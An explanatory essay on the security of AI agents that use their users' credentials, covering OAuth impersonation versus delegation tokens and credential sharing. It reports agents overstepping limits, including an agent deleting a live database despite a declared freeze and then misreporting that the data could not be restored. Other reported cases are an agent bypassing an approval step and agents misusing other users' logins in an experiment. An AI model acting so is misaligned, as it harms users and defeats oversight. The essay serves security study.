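# AI agents that act as their users: how the security risks differ from those of user and service authentication

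## How people and software services have been authenticated

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions at run time and carries them out through tools, programming interfaces or a web browser. People use agents to sort mail, write code, shop and pay bills, and much of this work requires access to accounts. The quickest way to provide that access is to let the agent use a person's existing password, open browser session, or a token that identifies that person. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes handing credentials to agents as already common and warns that businesses may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a human. Login systems were developed for people and conventional programs, each with its own attacks and defences, and the risks of agents are hard to judge without knowing both.

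### One login

Alice, a fictional accounts clerk, has an account on her company's online accounting system. The account has 60 permissions, one of which lets her approve payments of up to €10,000. In access control, Alice is a principal, meaning a person, organisation or program to which a system assigns an identity and permissions. The accounting system is the receiving service, which receives requests and either carries them out or refuses them.

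Alice enters her username and password, then provides a second proof, such as a touch on her security key. This is authentication, which establishes which principal is making a request. NIST's *Glossary* defines it more narrowly, as proof of possession and control of one or more "authenticators" that belong to an account. The narrower definition is more accurate because the system checks secrets and objects, and infers from them that the person at the keyboard is Alice. NIST also reserves "credential" for the record that ties an identity to such an authenticator. Most practitioners use the term for anything a principal presents to prove its identity or right of access, including passwords, keys, cookies and tokens, and this broader sense is more useful here.

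To spare Alice from entering her password with every request, the server generates a random secret after she logs in, at least 64 bits long under NIST's rules, and sends it to her browser. The browser stores the secret as a cookie and attaches it to every later request, and the server treats any request with that cookie as Alice's until the session ends. According to NIST's *Session Management*, a session connects the service to the software that the person is using, not to the person directly. To check that Alice is still present, the service runs two timers, one for the total length of the session and one for inactivity, and she has to log in again when either expires. Any activity in the session resets the inactivity timer.

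Later Alice opens an invoice for €4,200 and clicks "approve". The server uses the session to find her account, checks that the account may approve payments and that the amount is within the €10,000 limit, and releases the money. This is authorization, the decision about what a principal may do. The server would refuse a payment of €12,000 no matter how well Alice had proved who she was. It checks the account, the action and the amount, but not her reasons for approving the invoice.

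### One call between programs

The company also runs a conventional invoice program. Every night the program reads the new invoices, matches each one against a purchase order, and queues the matches for a person to approve. It has three permissions, one for each step. It runs under a service account, an identity that an organisation issues to a program rather than a person, traditionally for a fixed job.

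Programs that needed someone's data used to log in with that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most such connections now follow in some version, lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't limit that access or set an end date for it. The owner can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that lets software call a receiving service with stated permissions, known as the token's scope. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the site trusts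 and approves the request, and the printing service receives a token for the photos without seeing her password.

The invoice program needs no such approval, because it acts for itself. Its nightly call goes as follows:

1. The program sends its own identifier and secret to an authorization server, the machine that issues tokens, and requests its three permissions.
2. The authorization server checks the secret and returns an access token with those permissions as its scope and a time limit, commonly an hour or so.
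3. The program asks the accounting system for new invoices and puts the token in the header of the request.
4. The accounting system checks that the token is valid and unexpired and that its scope covers reading invoices. It then returns them.

If the program tried to approve a payment with the same token, the accounting system would reject the request with the error "insufficient_scope". This arrangement is OAuth's client credentials grant. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, requires it in *IDY.56 Mobile Connect Client Credentials Profile v1.0* (2022) wherever a server needs an access token "not tied to the user".

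Most tokens of this sort are bearer tokens. Under the bearer-token part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), any party that possesses a bearer token can use it in every way that any other possessor can, without proving that it holds a cryptographic key. Hardt acknowledges that the core standard gives the receiving service no way to ensure that the program presenting a token is the one the authorization server issued it to. NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after she has left the application. Some tokens carry a field, the actor claim, that names who is acting for the user, but a plain bearer token works without one.

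### Attacks on people

The threat model for human users is mostly about theft, because an outsider who wants to impersonate Alice must first get her password or another credential. Phishing is a familiar method. An email lures her to a counterfeit login page, where she types her password. NIST also lists keystroke loggers, password guessing, callers who pose as system administrators, and malicious code on the victim's own device.

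Multi-factor login makes the theft harder because the thief has to capture two different kinds of proof, but how much harder depends on the factors. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* rates passwords, one-time codes and codes sent to a phone as not phishing-resistant. Someone who types a password into a fake page will usually type a six-digit code into it too. NIST has also stopped accepting logins in which the user only compares two codes and approves a prompt on their phone. Attackers had found that they could send repeated prompts until a tired user approved one, so the user must now transfer the code from one device to the other. Security keys that need a physical touch protect against malware that tries to log in without the owner's knowledge. NIST calls the touch a check of "authentication intent", meaning the intent to log in.

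After Alice logs in, a thief can also take over her session by copying her session cookie, without needing her password or security key. To limit this, services hide the cookie from scripts on the page, send it only over encrypted connections and make it expire. Some newer designs require the browser to prove that it holds a key stored on Alice's device, which makes a copied cookie much less useful.

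Cross-site request forgery exploits a user's session without stealing the user's credentials. Suppose Alice is logged in to her bank in one browser window and follows a malicious link in another. The linked page makes her browser send the bank a transfer order with her session cookie attached, so the bank receives a request that Alice never meant to make, in a genuine session. The usual remedy is to require each such request to include an identifier that only the bank's own pages can supply. Engineers could treat the problem as a defect in how browsers attach cookies and fix it there, while keeping the general assumption that a request made in a user's session reflects the user's decision.

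Some services also monitor sessions after login. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) list the signals that such monitoring may use: usage patterns, speed and timing, typing cadence, device and browser features, location, and network address. Suppose Alice normally approves about thirty invoices a day. If her account approved four hundred in ten minutes from another country, the accounting system could end the session or make her log in again. NIST's rules make this monitoring optional, and it works well only if Alice's habits are regular.

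Users sometimes collude with attackers, and NIST says "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" to prevent this. Authentication can protect a credential from outsiders, but it does very little when the owner willingly hands the credential over.

### Attacks on services

A program's weak point is its key, since a program can't be tricked by a phishing email or worn down by repeated login prompts. According to NIST, developers usually give a program a long-lived key because that is the fastest way to get it working, and the key then sits unprotected in a configuration file or log where many people can read it. Anyone who finds the key can call the service, and many such keys have no scope, so they give access to everything the service offers. NIST attributes "numerous, substantial security incidents" over the years to static and long-lived tokens, but gives no count.

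Excess permissions make a leak worse. Administrators grant broad roles because narrow ones take work to define, and they leave old permissions in place when a program's job changes because removing one may break something. The same fear makes them put off rotation, the routine replacement of keys. Advice on rotation differs for people and programs. NIST tells services to make people change their passwords only when there is evidence of a compromise, not periodically. No person has to memorise a program's key, so replacing it often takes little effort once someone has automated the process, and a key that leaks after it has expired is harmless.

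The number of these accounts adds to the difficulty. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies that found 144 for every human identity. The figure is second-hand and depends heavily on what the analysts counted as an identity. But even a much lower ratio would leave administrators with more keys than they can manage by hand.

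The strongest current defence replaces the stored key with a workload identity. A workload is a running program, or one running copy of it, and a workload identity is a short-lived credential for that copy. Under SPIFFE, a widely used framework, an issuing authority checks properties of the requesting process before giving it a certificate or token. These credentials soon expire, and a stolen one is useless after that. Otsuka and colleagues note that this method proves a trusted process is connecting but does not guarantee what the process will do next. That limit hardly matters for the invoice program, because anyone can read its code to find out what it will do.

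### What both models take for granted

The company assumes that when Alice is logged in, she decides her own actions. She may be careless or even dishonest, but the company treats any approval from her session as hers, and it has payment limits, training and employment law for when she approves the wrong thing. It treats phishing, cookie theft and forged requests as intrusions by someone else, and its defences aim to keep that person out.

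A service such as the invoice program is assumed to carry out only the steps its programmers wrote, which makes narrow permissions practical. Someone can read the code, find the three calls it makes, and grant permission for only those. A bug may cause the program to match the wrong invoices, but the program still cannot approve a payment, and the programmers can reproduce and fix the bug.

Authentication of both people and services also assumes that one credential stands for one actor with steady habits. NIST defines an identifier as belonging to "a single, unique entity" within its context. Audit logs depend on each credential having only one user. If only Alice can use her account, an entry under her name is evidence of what she did. If that evidence is good enough, the company has non-repudiation, meaning that she cannot credibly deny the act. Behavioural monitoring also depends on there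 being one actor, because a pattern that mixes two actors is a poor baseline for either.

None of this was ever strictly true. Colleagues share passwords, and attackers have long supplied input that programs then run as code. But these were recognisable exceptions, and security teams had rules against sharing passwords and fixes for programs that ran input as code.

### An agent gets Alice's invoices

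Now the company asks an agent to handle Alice's invoices. A draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as able to make decisions and take action with limited human supervision, in contrast to the code-based automation of the past decade and more. The kind of agent it describes takes in instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes it, possibly acts, and returns a response. It may fetch more material several times before it finishes.

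Suppose an invoice arrives without a purchase order number and with new bank details for the supplier. The conventional program finds no match and sets the invoice aside. Alice would probably ring the supplier. The agent might search her mailbox for the order, open the supplier's website, change the bank details on file and approve the payment, or it might just search the mailbox and then ask her. No programmer specified these steps in advance, and the agent may handle the next invoice of the same kind differently. This casts doubt on the assumption about fixed code, and therefore on the practice of granting narrow permissions. The program's three permissions are too few for the unusual cases that make an agent worth having, while Alice's 60 include many that no invoice will require. Booth and colleagues ask their readers how an organisation can establish "least privilege", the smallest set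 of permissions that suffices, for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed.

If the agent works through Alice's own session, the assumptions about people are also in doubt. Alice asked for the invoices to be dealt with, but the model chose the individual steps after reading emails and web pages that other people wrote. Those may contain instructions that an outsider planted for the agent to follow, which is known as prompt injection. Alice and the agent now share one session cookie. The agent can work through the night at a pace no clerk could sustain, and the accounting system records every approval, up to €10,000 each, under Alice's name.

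## Impersonating a user and acting for a user by delegation

An agent that works in Alice's session is impersonating her. Identity engineers use the word not only for fraud but also for arrangements that the user and the company have both approved. Their definition predates today's agents and comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. One common case they had in mind was a server that receives a user's request and has to call a second server to fulfil it.

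Under their definition, a principal that impersonates another gets all the rights the other has "within some defined rights context", and nobody in that context can tell the two apart. An authorization server may limit that context to a few permissions, a few minutes or a single use. The server that issues the tokens may know about the impersonation, but the service that receives the request treats it as coming from the impersonated user.

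With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. Alice gives it some of her rights, and the receiving service knows that the agent is representing her when it uses them. Jones and colleagues add that a principal acting for itself is neither impersonating anyone nor using delegated rights. The company's nightly invoice program is an example.

### Two tokens for Alice

The difference is easiest to see in the tokens themselves. RFC 8693 uses JSON Web Tokens, which are short lists of labelled statements, or claims, that the issuer typically signs. Suppose the company's login server issues tokens for the accounting system. If it lets the agent impersonate Alice, the token might contain the following:

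```json
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.approve",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

The claims give the issuer, the service that the token is for, the subject (the person whose rights it carries), the permissions and the expiry time. The expiry time is in seconds since 1970 and works out at 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. For delegation, the login server adds an actor claim:

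```json
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.approve",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

With the impersonation token, the accounting system can run its usual checks and apply Alice's €10,000 limit. But the token doesn't show whether Alice or the agent sent the request. The accounting system therefore can't apply a lower limit to the agent, and it can't reject the agent's tokens without rejecting Alice's too.

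The delegation token allows the same checks and also lets the company write rules for the agent. The company could let Alice approve payments of up to €10,000 herself but only up to €500 through the agent. The accounting system could refuse any change of bank details that comes through the agent, or reject every token that names the agent while Alice keeps working. Someone has to program these rules, though, because an accounting system that ignores the actor claim will treat the two tokens alike.

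Actor claims can also record a chain of delegation. If the invoice agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the new token can name the second agent as the current actor, with the invoice agent nested inside as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its access decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. The accounting system may log the invoice agent's earlier role, but it must not refuse the payment because of it.

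Both example tokens carry the same permissions. With delegation, the accounting system has more information about who is making a request, but the scope determines how much access the request has. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse of either kind of token. Delegation also doesn't prevent theft. If the second token is a bearer token, a thief who copies it will appear to be the invoice agent acting for Alice.

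### How an agent comes to appear as its user

A login server that issues the first token has at least made a decision about the agent, but more often an agent appears as its user without any such decision.

The simplest way is for Alice to type her username and password into the agent's settings. The agent logs in as she would, and the accounting system opens a session in her name with all 60 of her permissions. Sometimes the agent asks her for the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent can also use it to request credentials, although the MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

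An agent with Alice's session cookie can skip the login, as a cookie thief can. Alice might export the cookie from her browser or, as is common with browser agents, let the agent work in a browser where she is already logged in.

Many services also let users create a personal token or key in their account settings, which Alice can paste into the agent's configuration file. The service then treats every request that carries the token as hers. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by a group of identity specialists at the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit behind the OpenID Connect login standard, describes live systems that stored tokens for agents to use. These tokens lasted four months, which makes them close to permanent keys. The response also lists cases where a user adds a secret to get an agent working and later finds it hard to delete or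 replace.

If the agent runs on Alice's laptop, she may not have to give it any credentials. The operating system starts the agent under her user account, so it can open her files, run commands and use the logins that other programs have saved. NIST says that this lets an agent impersonate the user and gives it broad access, and suggests running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. Alice may not realise that she has shared a credential, since she only installed a program. The OpenID Foundation says that users who run local agents for convenience are unknowingly giving them access to company email and documents.

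Impersonation can occur even in a system designed for delegation. To obtain a delegation token, the agent sends the login server a subject token for Alice and an actor token for itself, and the server validates both. Alice's token may include a "may_act" claim naming a party allowed to act for her, which the server can check before issuing the new token. If the agent omits the actor token, delegation is impossible, and any token it gets will name only Alice. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both Alice and the agent.

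A later token exchange can also remove the actor's name. Suppose the agent sends a token with both names to a tool server, which needs data from the accounting system and exchanges the token for one that names only Alice. The accounting system then receives no information about the agent. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP had not fully standardised how a tool server logs in to the services behind it, so developers often built their own solutions. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar gap in OAuth, where the actor claim exists but the specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. The document is one engineer's draft proposal for a standard that would fill the gap.

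### How common credential sharing is

NIST and the OpenID Foundation both describe credential sharing as common, but neither has measured it. NIST's August 2026 post relies on public comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and on discussions with people who work on agents. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses to the paper. People who comment on a NIST paper about agent identity are not a random sample, and the post gives no figure for how many reported credential sharing.

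The OpenID Foundation has been making the same point for longer. In October 2025, South wrote that agents "often act indistinguishably from users", giving as examples agents that read the screen or operate a browser. In its March 2026 response, the foundation called credential sharing widespread and the most pressing security threat affecting agents. In two examples from its members, private equity firms had AI assistants that logged in to email and document systems with partners' credentials to research mergers, and insurance companies had agents that decided claims while logged in as human adjusters.

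These examples are more concrete than anything in NIST's post, but they are second-hand reports about unnamed firms, and the group doesn't say how many firms its members looked at. The Foundation also has a stake in the remedy, since it publishes some of the standards it recommends.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by the software vendor Gravitee, which found that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. They say the remaining organisations use inherited human credentials, but give no separate figure for them. The 45.6% is a poor measure of impersonation, because a shared key often belongs to an application or a team rather than a person, which makes it more like a shared service account.

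The evidence shows that identity specialists repeatedly encounter credential sharing, but not what proportion of agents work this way. The reports are plausible because identity teams told the OpenID Foundation's members that they had days, not months, to connect agents to company systems, and used the keys they already had. Consumer services face a harder problem because they have little or no control over the agents that customers bring. NIST reports broad agreement that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one.

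### Four ways to handle the invoices

The company has four options. Alice can do the work herself, the agent can do it as Alice, the agent can use one service account for all the clerks, or the agent can act for Alice by delegation.

| Arrangement | Identity the accounting system receives | What is within reach | How the company stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice acts herself | Alice | Alice's records and permissions | There is no agent to stop |
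| The agent acts as Alice | Alice | At most Alice's records and permissions | End her session or replace her password or token |
| The agent uses a shared service account | The service account | Everything the account may do, possibly with every clerk's records | Disable the account, which stops the agent for all clerks |
| The agent acts by delegation | Alice and the agent | The part of Alice's access that the token covers | Reject or revoke the agent's tokens and leave Alice's alone |

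Security guidance generally condemns impersonation, and NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", but impersonation has an advantage over a shared service account, which can expose one user's data to another. Suppose the company has eight clerks, each of whom may see only their own suppliers' records. An agent that serves all eight through one service account needs access to every supplier's records. If Alice's colleague Ben asks it about one of her suppliers, the accounting system returns the record because the service account is allowed to read it. Only the agent's own code or instructions can keep the data from Ben, and a language model may not follow its instructions every time.

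If the agent works as Ben instead, the accounting system itself refuses the request, because Ben has no access to Alice's suppliers. The company doesn't have to rebuild its access rules inside the agent or trust the model to apply them. This may well matter more to the company than knowing which software sent the request. South expects most companies to give agents an improved kind of service account in the near term, with the agent's model, provider and version in its identity token. The token would give the accounting system more information about the agent, but it still wouldn't identify the clerk making the request.

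Impersonation can also be narrow. In the first worked example in RFC 8693, a server exchanges a user's token for a new one that works only at a single backend service and expires after one minute. This is impersonation because the request includes no actor token. An agent with the new token could do far less damage than one with a delegation token that lasted for months and covered all 60 of Alice's permissions.

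Most of the impersonation that NIST and the OpenID Foundation describe is much broader than this. If Alice shares her password with the agent, it gets all her permissions with no end date, and the company can't give it a lower payment limit than hers. A service account at least shows that software approved a payment, even if the log can't show for whom.

Delegation can combine the advantages of both, because the accounting system can apply both Ben's restrictions and the agent's, but the system needs a rule for combining them. If Ben may approve €10,000 and the company allows the agent €500, the sensible limit is €500, but RFC 8693 leaves that choice to whoever runs the system. The OpenID Foundation lists the lack of clear rules for combining user and agent permissions as a gap in current frameworks. Until a company has chosen a rule and its receiving services apply it, narrow impersonation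 may be safer for an agent that serves many people.

### Impostors

In all these arrangements, Alice wants the agent to work for her. Two other kinds of deception, often called impersonation, involve an outsider she never authorized.

An outsider may pose as the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital's agent sending treatment details to an insurer's agent, which checks the patient's cover. If the two agents don't authenticate each other, a malicious agent could claim to be the hospital's and submit fraudulent claims. The insurer can prevent this by requiring proof that the agent belongs to the hospital.

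An outsider may also pose as the user when giving instructions to the agent. Someone might email the invoice agent from an address that resembles Alice's and tell it to pay a supplier. The agent would log in to the accounting system with a genuine credential, and even a delegation token would be accurate, since it would name Alice and her agent. The mistake would have happened earlier, when the agent accepted the email as hers. South therefore treats authenticating the agent and authenticating the user who delegates to it as separate tasks. A company could do both well and still have agents that impersonate their users, if those users share their logins with them.

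### Three cases that test the definitions

A calendar app that Alice has allowed to read her events is the most familiar example of consented access. It gets its token through OAuth, as the photo-printing service did. If the token carries a "client_id" claim identifying the app that requested it, the provider can distinguish the app's requests from Alice's own and cut off the app alone. This is delegation in substance, even if the token has no actor claim, which would otherwise suggest impersonation. South likewise accepts a client field in place of an actor claim if the token identifies both the user and the agent.

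South and colleagues think that access for agents need not differ much from this, but they set a stricter test. A third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that it has the necessary permissions. The calendar token can meet the last two conditions and fail the first. If Alice had already given the app permission to change events, its developer could add a language model that declined meetings on her behalf, and the token could stay the same. The client identifier may not help much either, because MCP has allowed any client to register itself automatically. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer.

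Suppose Alice leaves the company while her agent is still working through a batch of invoices, and the company disables her account. An agent that uses her password will fail at its next login, but one with a token may be able to continue. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the input and output tokens, so cancelling Alice's token doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's. They also allow the server to issue a refresh token, a credential for obtaining new access tokens, when software needs access after the user's own credential has expired. If no one revokes the refresh token, the agent could go on approving payments on behalf of a former employee, and if its tokens name only Alice, she will appear to have approved them herself.

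Stopping every agent when its user leaves would cause other problems. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee by ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. If the manager who started the agent resigns halfway through, the new employee still needs to be set up. South therefore proposes that such agents have a durable identity, separate from that of the user who started them. An attacker who took over that identity could use it in several systems for a long time, so South also wants companies to revoke the agent's current credentials and delete its identity everywhere when they retire the agent. Booth and colleagues ask a related question, whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The two definitions in RFC 8693 describe who appears in a request but don't determine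 when the authority behind it should end.

The last case, from South, is a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may post confidential salaries to people who have no right to see them. Delegation doesn't prevent this, because the payroll system receives a token that correctly names the officer and the agent, and releases data that the officer is entitled to see. The leak occurs afterwards, when the agent posts its answer to everyone in the chat.

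The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when an agent acts for a channel of twelve people with different levels of access, and says that current frameworks have no way to express the answer. If the agent may use everything that any member can see, all twelve can reach that information through the agent. If it may use only what all twelve can see, nothing leaks to other members, but the member with the least access limits what the agent can do for the rest. A carefully restricted service account may work better than impersonation or delegation. The agent would act for itself, with access only to what every member may see, and someone would have to review its permissions whenever a new person joined the channel.

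## Why a valid credential no longer shows an intended action

Whichever arrangement the company picks for its invoices, the accounting system learns at most who is making a request and for whom. It doesn't learn whether anyone wanted that particular request. With Alice at the keyboard this hardly matters, because a payment that she approves is nearly always one that she meant to approve. With an agent it matters much more. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

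1. An access system doesn't observe intent. It checks a credential and some permissions, and the people who rely on the system infer from a valid request that someone intended the action.
2. When a person uses the credential, the inference rests on her own judgement, because she chooses each action herself.
3. When a conventional service uses it, the inference rests on the code, because programmers wrote the steps and others could review them before the program ran.
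4. An agent chooses its actions at run time, so the user has not chosen them and no reviewer has read them in advance.
5. Therefore, a valid credential in an agent's hands does not show that anyone intended the action.

Some services come close to checking what the user intends. A bank may ask the user to authenticate again for a specific transfer and show the payee and amount beside the confirmation button, but it still only infers that a person read the screen. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, notes in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that such a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the button itself. For risky requests, he would require something an agent can't produce, such as a biometric check.

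The difference between agents and services also matters when writing access rules. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that nobody can list an agent's calls by reading its code, as they could a service's, because the model picks each call at runtime and fills in details such as the payee and the amount. A network rule that lets an agent reach a payments system therefore doesn't limit which payments it may make. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds controls for agents, and they report no measured results. But the fourth premise doesn't depend on their product, since it follows from how agents work.

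How well a valid credential shows an intended action depends on the agent's design. If the model only sorts invoices into "match" and "no match", and ordinary code does the rest, reviewers have seen every possible action beforehand. If the user reads and approves each step, she has intended each step. But according to NIST, users learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask too often, which makes their approval poor evidence of intent.

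Most of what an agent does may still be exactly what its user wanted, but a valid credential doesn't show whether a particular action was. To find out, the company would need other evidence, such as Alice's instructions or a record of what she confirmed.

When Alice set her agent to work, she intended an outcome, but not necessarily every action the agent might take to reach it. Vuppala makes the same point about an employee who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. She describes the result she wants, but not a permission. If Alice's agent changes a supplier's bank details on the way to paying an invoice, she wanted the invoice paid and may never have thought about the bank details. People can be responsible for things they didn't intend, so the company might still hold her responsible for the change.

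The same problem arises when an agent uses a service account or a delegation token instead of impersonating its user. Impersonation makes it worse because the accounting system cannot distinguish the agent from Alice, so it still treats her valid session as a sign of her wishes.

### Surplus permissions and speed

To process an ordinary invoice, the agent needs three of Alice's 60 permissions: to read the invoice, look up the purchase order and approve the payment. If it acts as Alice, it also holds the other 57, which might let it add suppliers, change bank details or export the supplier list. Alice has had all 60 for years without causing trouble, because she knows which ones each invoice needs. An agent may use any of them if the model picks it as a step towards getting the invoice paid. NIST expects this of agents with broad instructions, which may try several ways to reach a goal and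 use tools or data that nobody anticipated.

The agent's speed is a separate problem. Suppose it approves 600 payments an hour and starts treating payment reminders as new invoices. If nobody intervenes for half an hour, it can make 300 payments, which total €3 million at Alice's limit of €10,000 each.

These figures are invented, and the total is an upper bound because it assumes that every payment is wrong and as large as the limit allows, and that the bank stops none of them. If each payment were €4,200, like the invoice Alice approved earlier, the total would be €1.26 million. Alice approves about thirty invoices in an eight-hour day, so in the same half hour she would approve two and could misdirect at most €20,000.

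The upper bound on the total paid is the number of payments per hour, times the hours before someone intervenes, times the limit per payment. A company can reduce any of the three or cap the total directly.

| Control | Payments possible in half an hour | Most that could go out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's €10,000 limit only | 300 | €3,000,000 |
| €500 limit per payment | 300 | €150,000 |
| 30 payments an hour | 15 | €150,000 |
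| Both of these limits | 15 | €7,500 |
| €50,000 limit per day | 5 at €10,000 each | €50,000 |

The €500 limit and the rate limit allow the same total in payments but affect the work differently. With a €500 limit, the agent can't pay the €4,200 invoice at all, and if it is impersonating Alice, the limit also applies to her. A limit of 30 payments an hour barely affects her own work, so the company can put it on her account even when the accounting system can't tell her from the agent. Faster detection also limits the number of payments. If an alarm stopped the agent after three minutes, the agent could have made 30 payments, worth €300,000 at most.

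Removing the 57 surplus permissions would not change any number in the table, because the agent would keep the permission to approve payments, which it needs. The limits in the table also would not stop the agent from exporting the supplier list.

### Three cases without an attacker

In each of the following cases, an agent took or attempted a drastic step, though no outsider had planted instructions for it. The cases differ in whose access the agent used and how strong the evidence is.

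The best-known case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's article on that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, and service was interrupted for 13 hours.

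Amazon confirms the disruption but rejects this explanation. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon attributes the disruption to user error, specifically a "misconfigured role". A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected".

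Kiro therefore used the engineer's role as its credential. The two accounts agree on this, since the Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. This is similar to an agent working in Alice's session.

Amazon concludes that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The broad role explains why AWS's systems accepted the deletion, but not why it was requested. Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error, but replies that an agent made this one.

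The argument depends mostly on whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization before any action unless its user configures it otherwise. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If the engineer read the plan and agreed to it, then a person intended the deletion, and Amazon is right that the case has little to do with agents. If the engineer had switched the prompts off, the valid role showed only that someone had let Kiro work. It is unclear from Amazon's statement which happened. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production, the live systems that customers use, which suggests that it no longer wanted to rely on the role alone.

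The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and because of this dispute, the event is not suitable as evidence.

The evidence about intent is clearer in a case from July 2025, because the user had forbidden the action beforehand. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them to an agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze". According to his posts, reported by Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

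When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and run commands without permission. A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, and this agent's earlier claim that Lemkin couldn't restore the data was wrong. He later restored it, although Fast Company, in a passage quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery.

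Nothing in these reports suggests that Lemkin had lent the agent a password. The Fast Company passage describes an app he had built entirely on Replit, with Replit's own database and agent. According to a Replit announcement reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, apps on the platform had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. The agent therefore most likely reached the live records through access that the platform gave it for development work. It wasn't impersonating Lemkin, but the database still accepted a valid command that he had expressly ruled out, so the credential didn't show what he intended.

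The database accepted the command because the freeze was an instruction to the agent and did not change its permissions. Replit responded by changing the access. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers now get a separate development database by default, where they can test changes without endangering live data.

The last case, from Vuppala's article, caused no reported damage. His team was testing an assistant meant to file access requests for someone else to approve. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Vuppala writes that within seconds, without being told to, the agent skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint, the address software uses to change who can see what.

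This is one person's recollection, with no log and no named company, and he doesn't say which credential the agent used or whether the attempt succeeded. He also retells the incident with a fictional employee, Emily, who asks the assistant outright to "just give me access". If the tester used similar words, the agent did roughly what its user asked. But the tester had no authority to grant access, and the dashboard's owner, who may have had it, didn't know about the request. In Biometric Update's version of events, the user's intent and the organisation's differ, and a valid sign-in doesn't show which of them a request reflects.

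### An experiment with other people's logins

None of these cases has a full public record of what the agent did, so in *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced such records by experiment. They studied agents that serve several people and keep one shared memory. Such an agent may write Alice's password in a note while working for her, then retrieve that note while working for Bob.

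The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which 99 fictional users have accounts with Amazon, Gmail, Venmo and other services. An agent writes code that logs in to these apps and changes their data. If it lacks a password, it can look up the requester's own. The researchers could therefore label every call with the account it used, and compare the other user's account before and after the agent ran.

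They separated three events. In exposure, another user's login reaches the text that the model reads. In misuse, the agent makes a call from inside that user's account. In harm, the account ends up changed. In AppWorld each event requires the one before it, so

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse, given exposure) × P(harm, given misuse).

In tests by So and colleagues, memory searches often returned another user's login but agents seldom used it, so counting exposures alone would have greatly overstated misuse. The researchers built a memory from all 763 successful logins in the users' histories and checked what 414 tasks would retrieve from it. In their main set-up, another user's login was among the top five notes for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 variations of the memory and the search method, this figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. With DeepSeek Flash, the agent used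 another user's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. With Claude Sonnet 5, it did so in none of 30 runs with the second wording.

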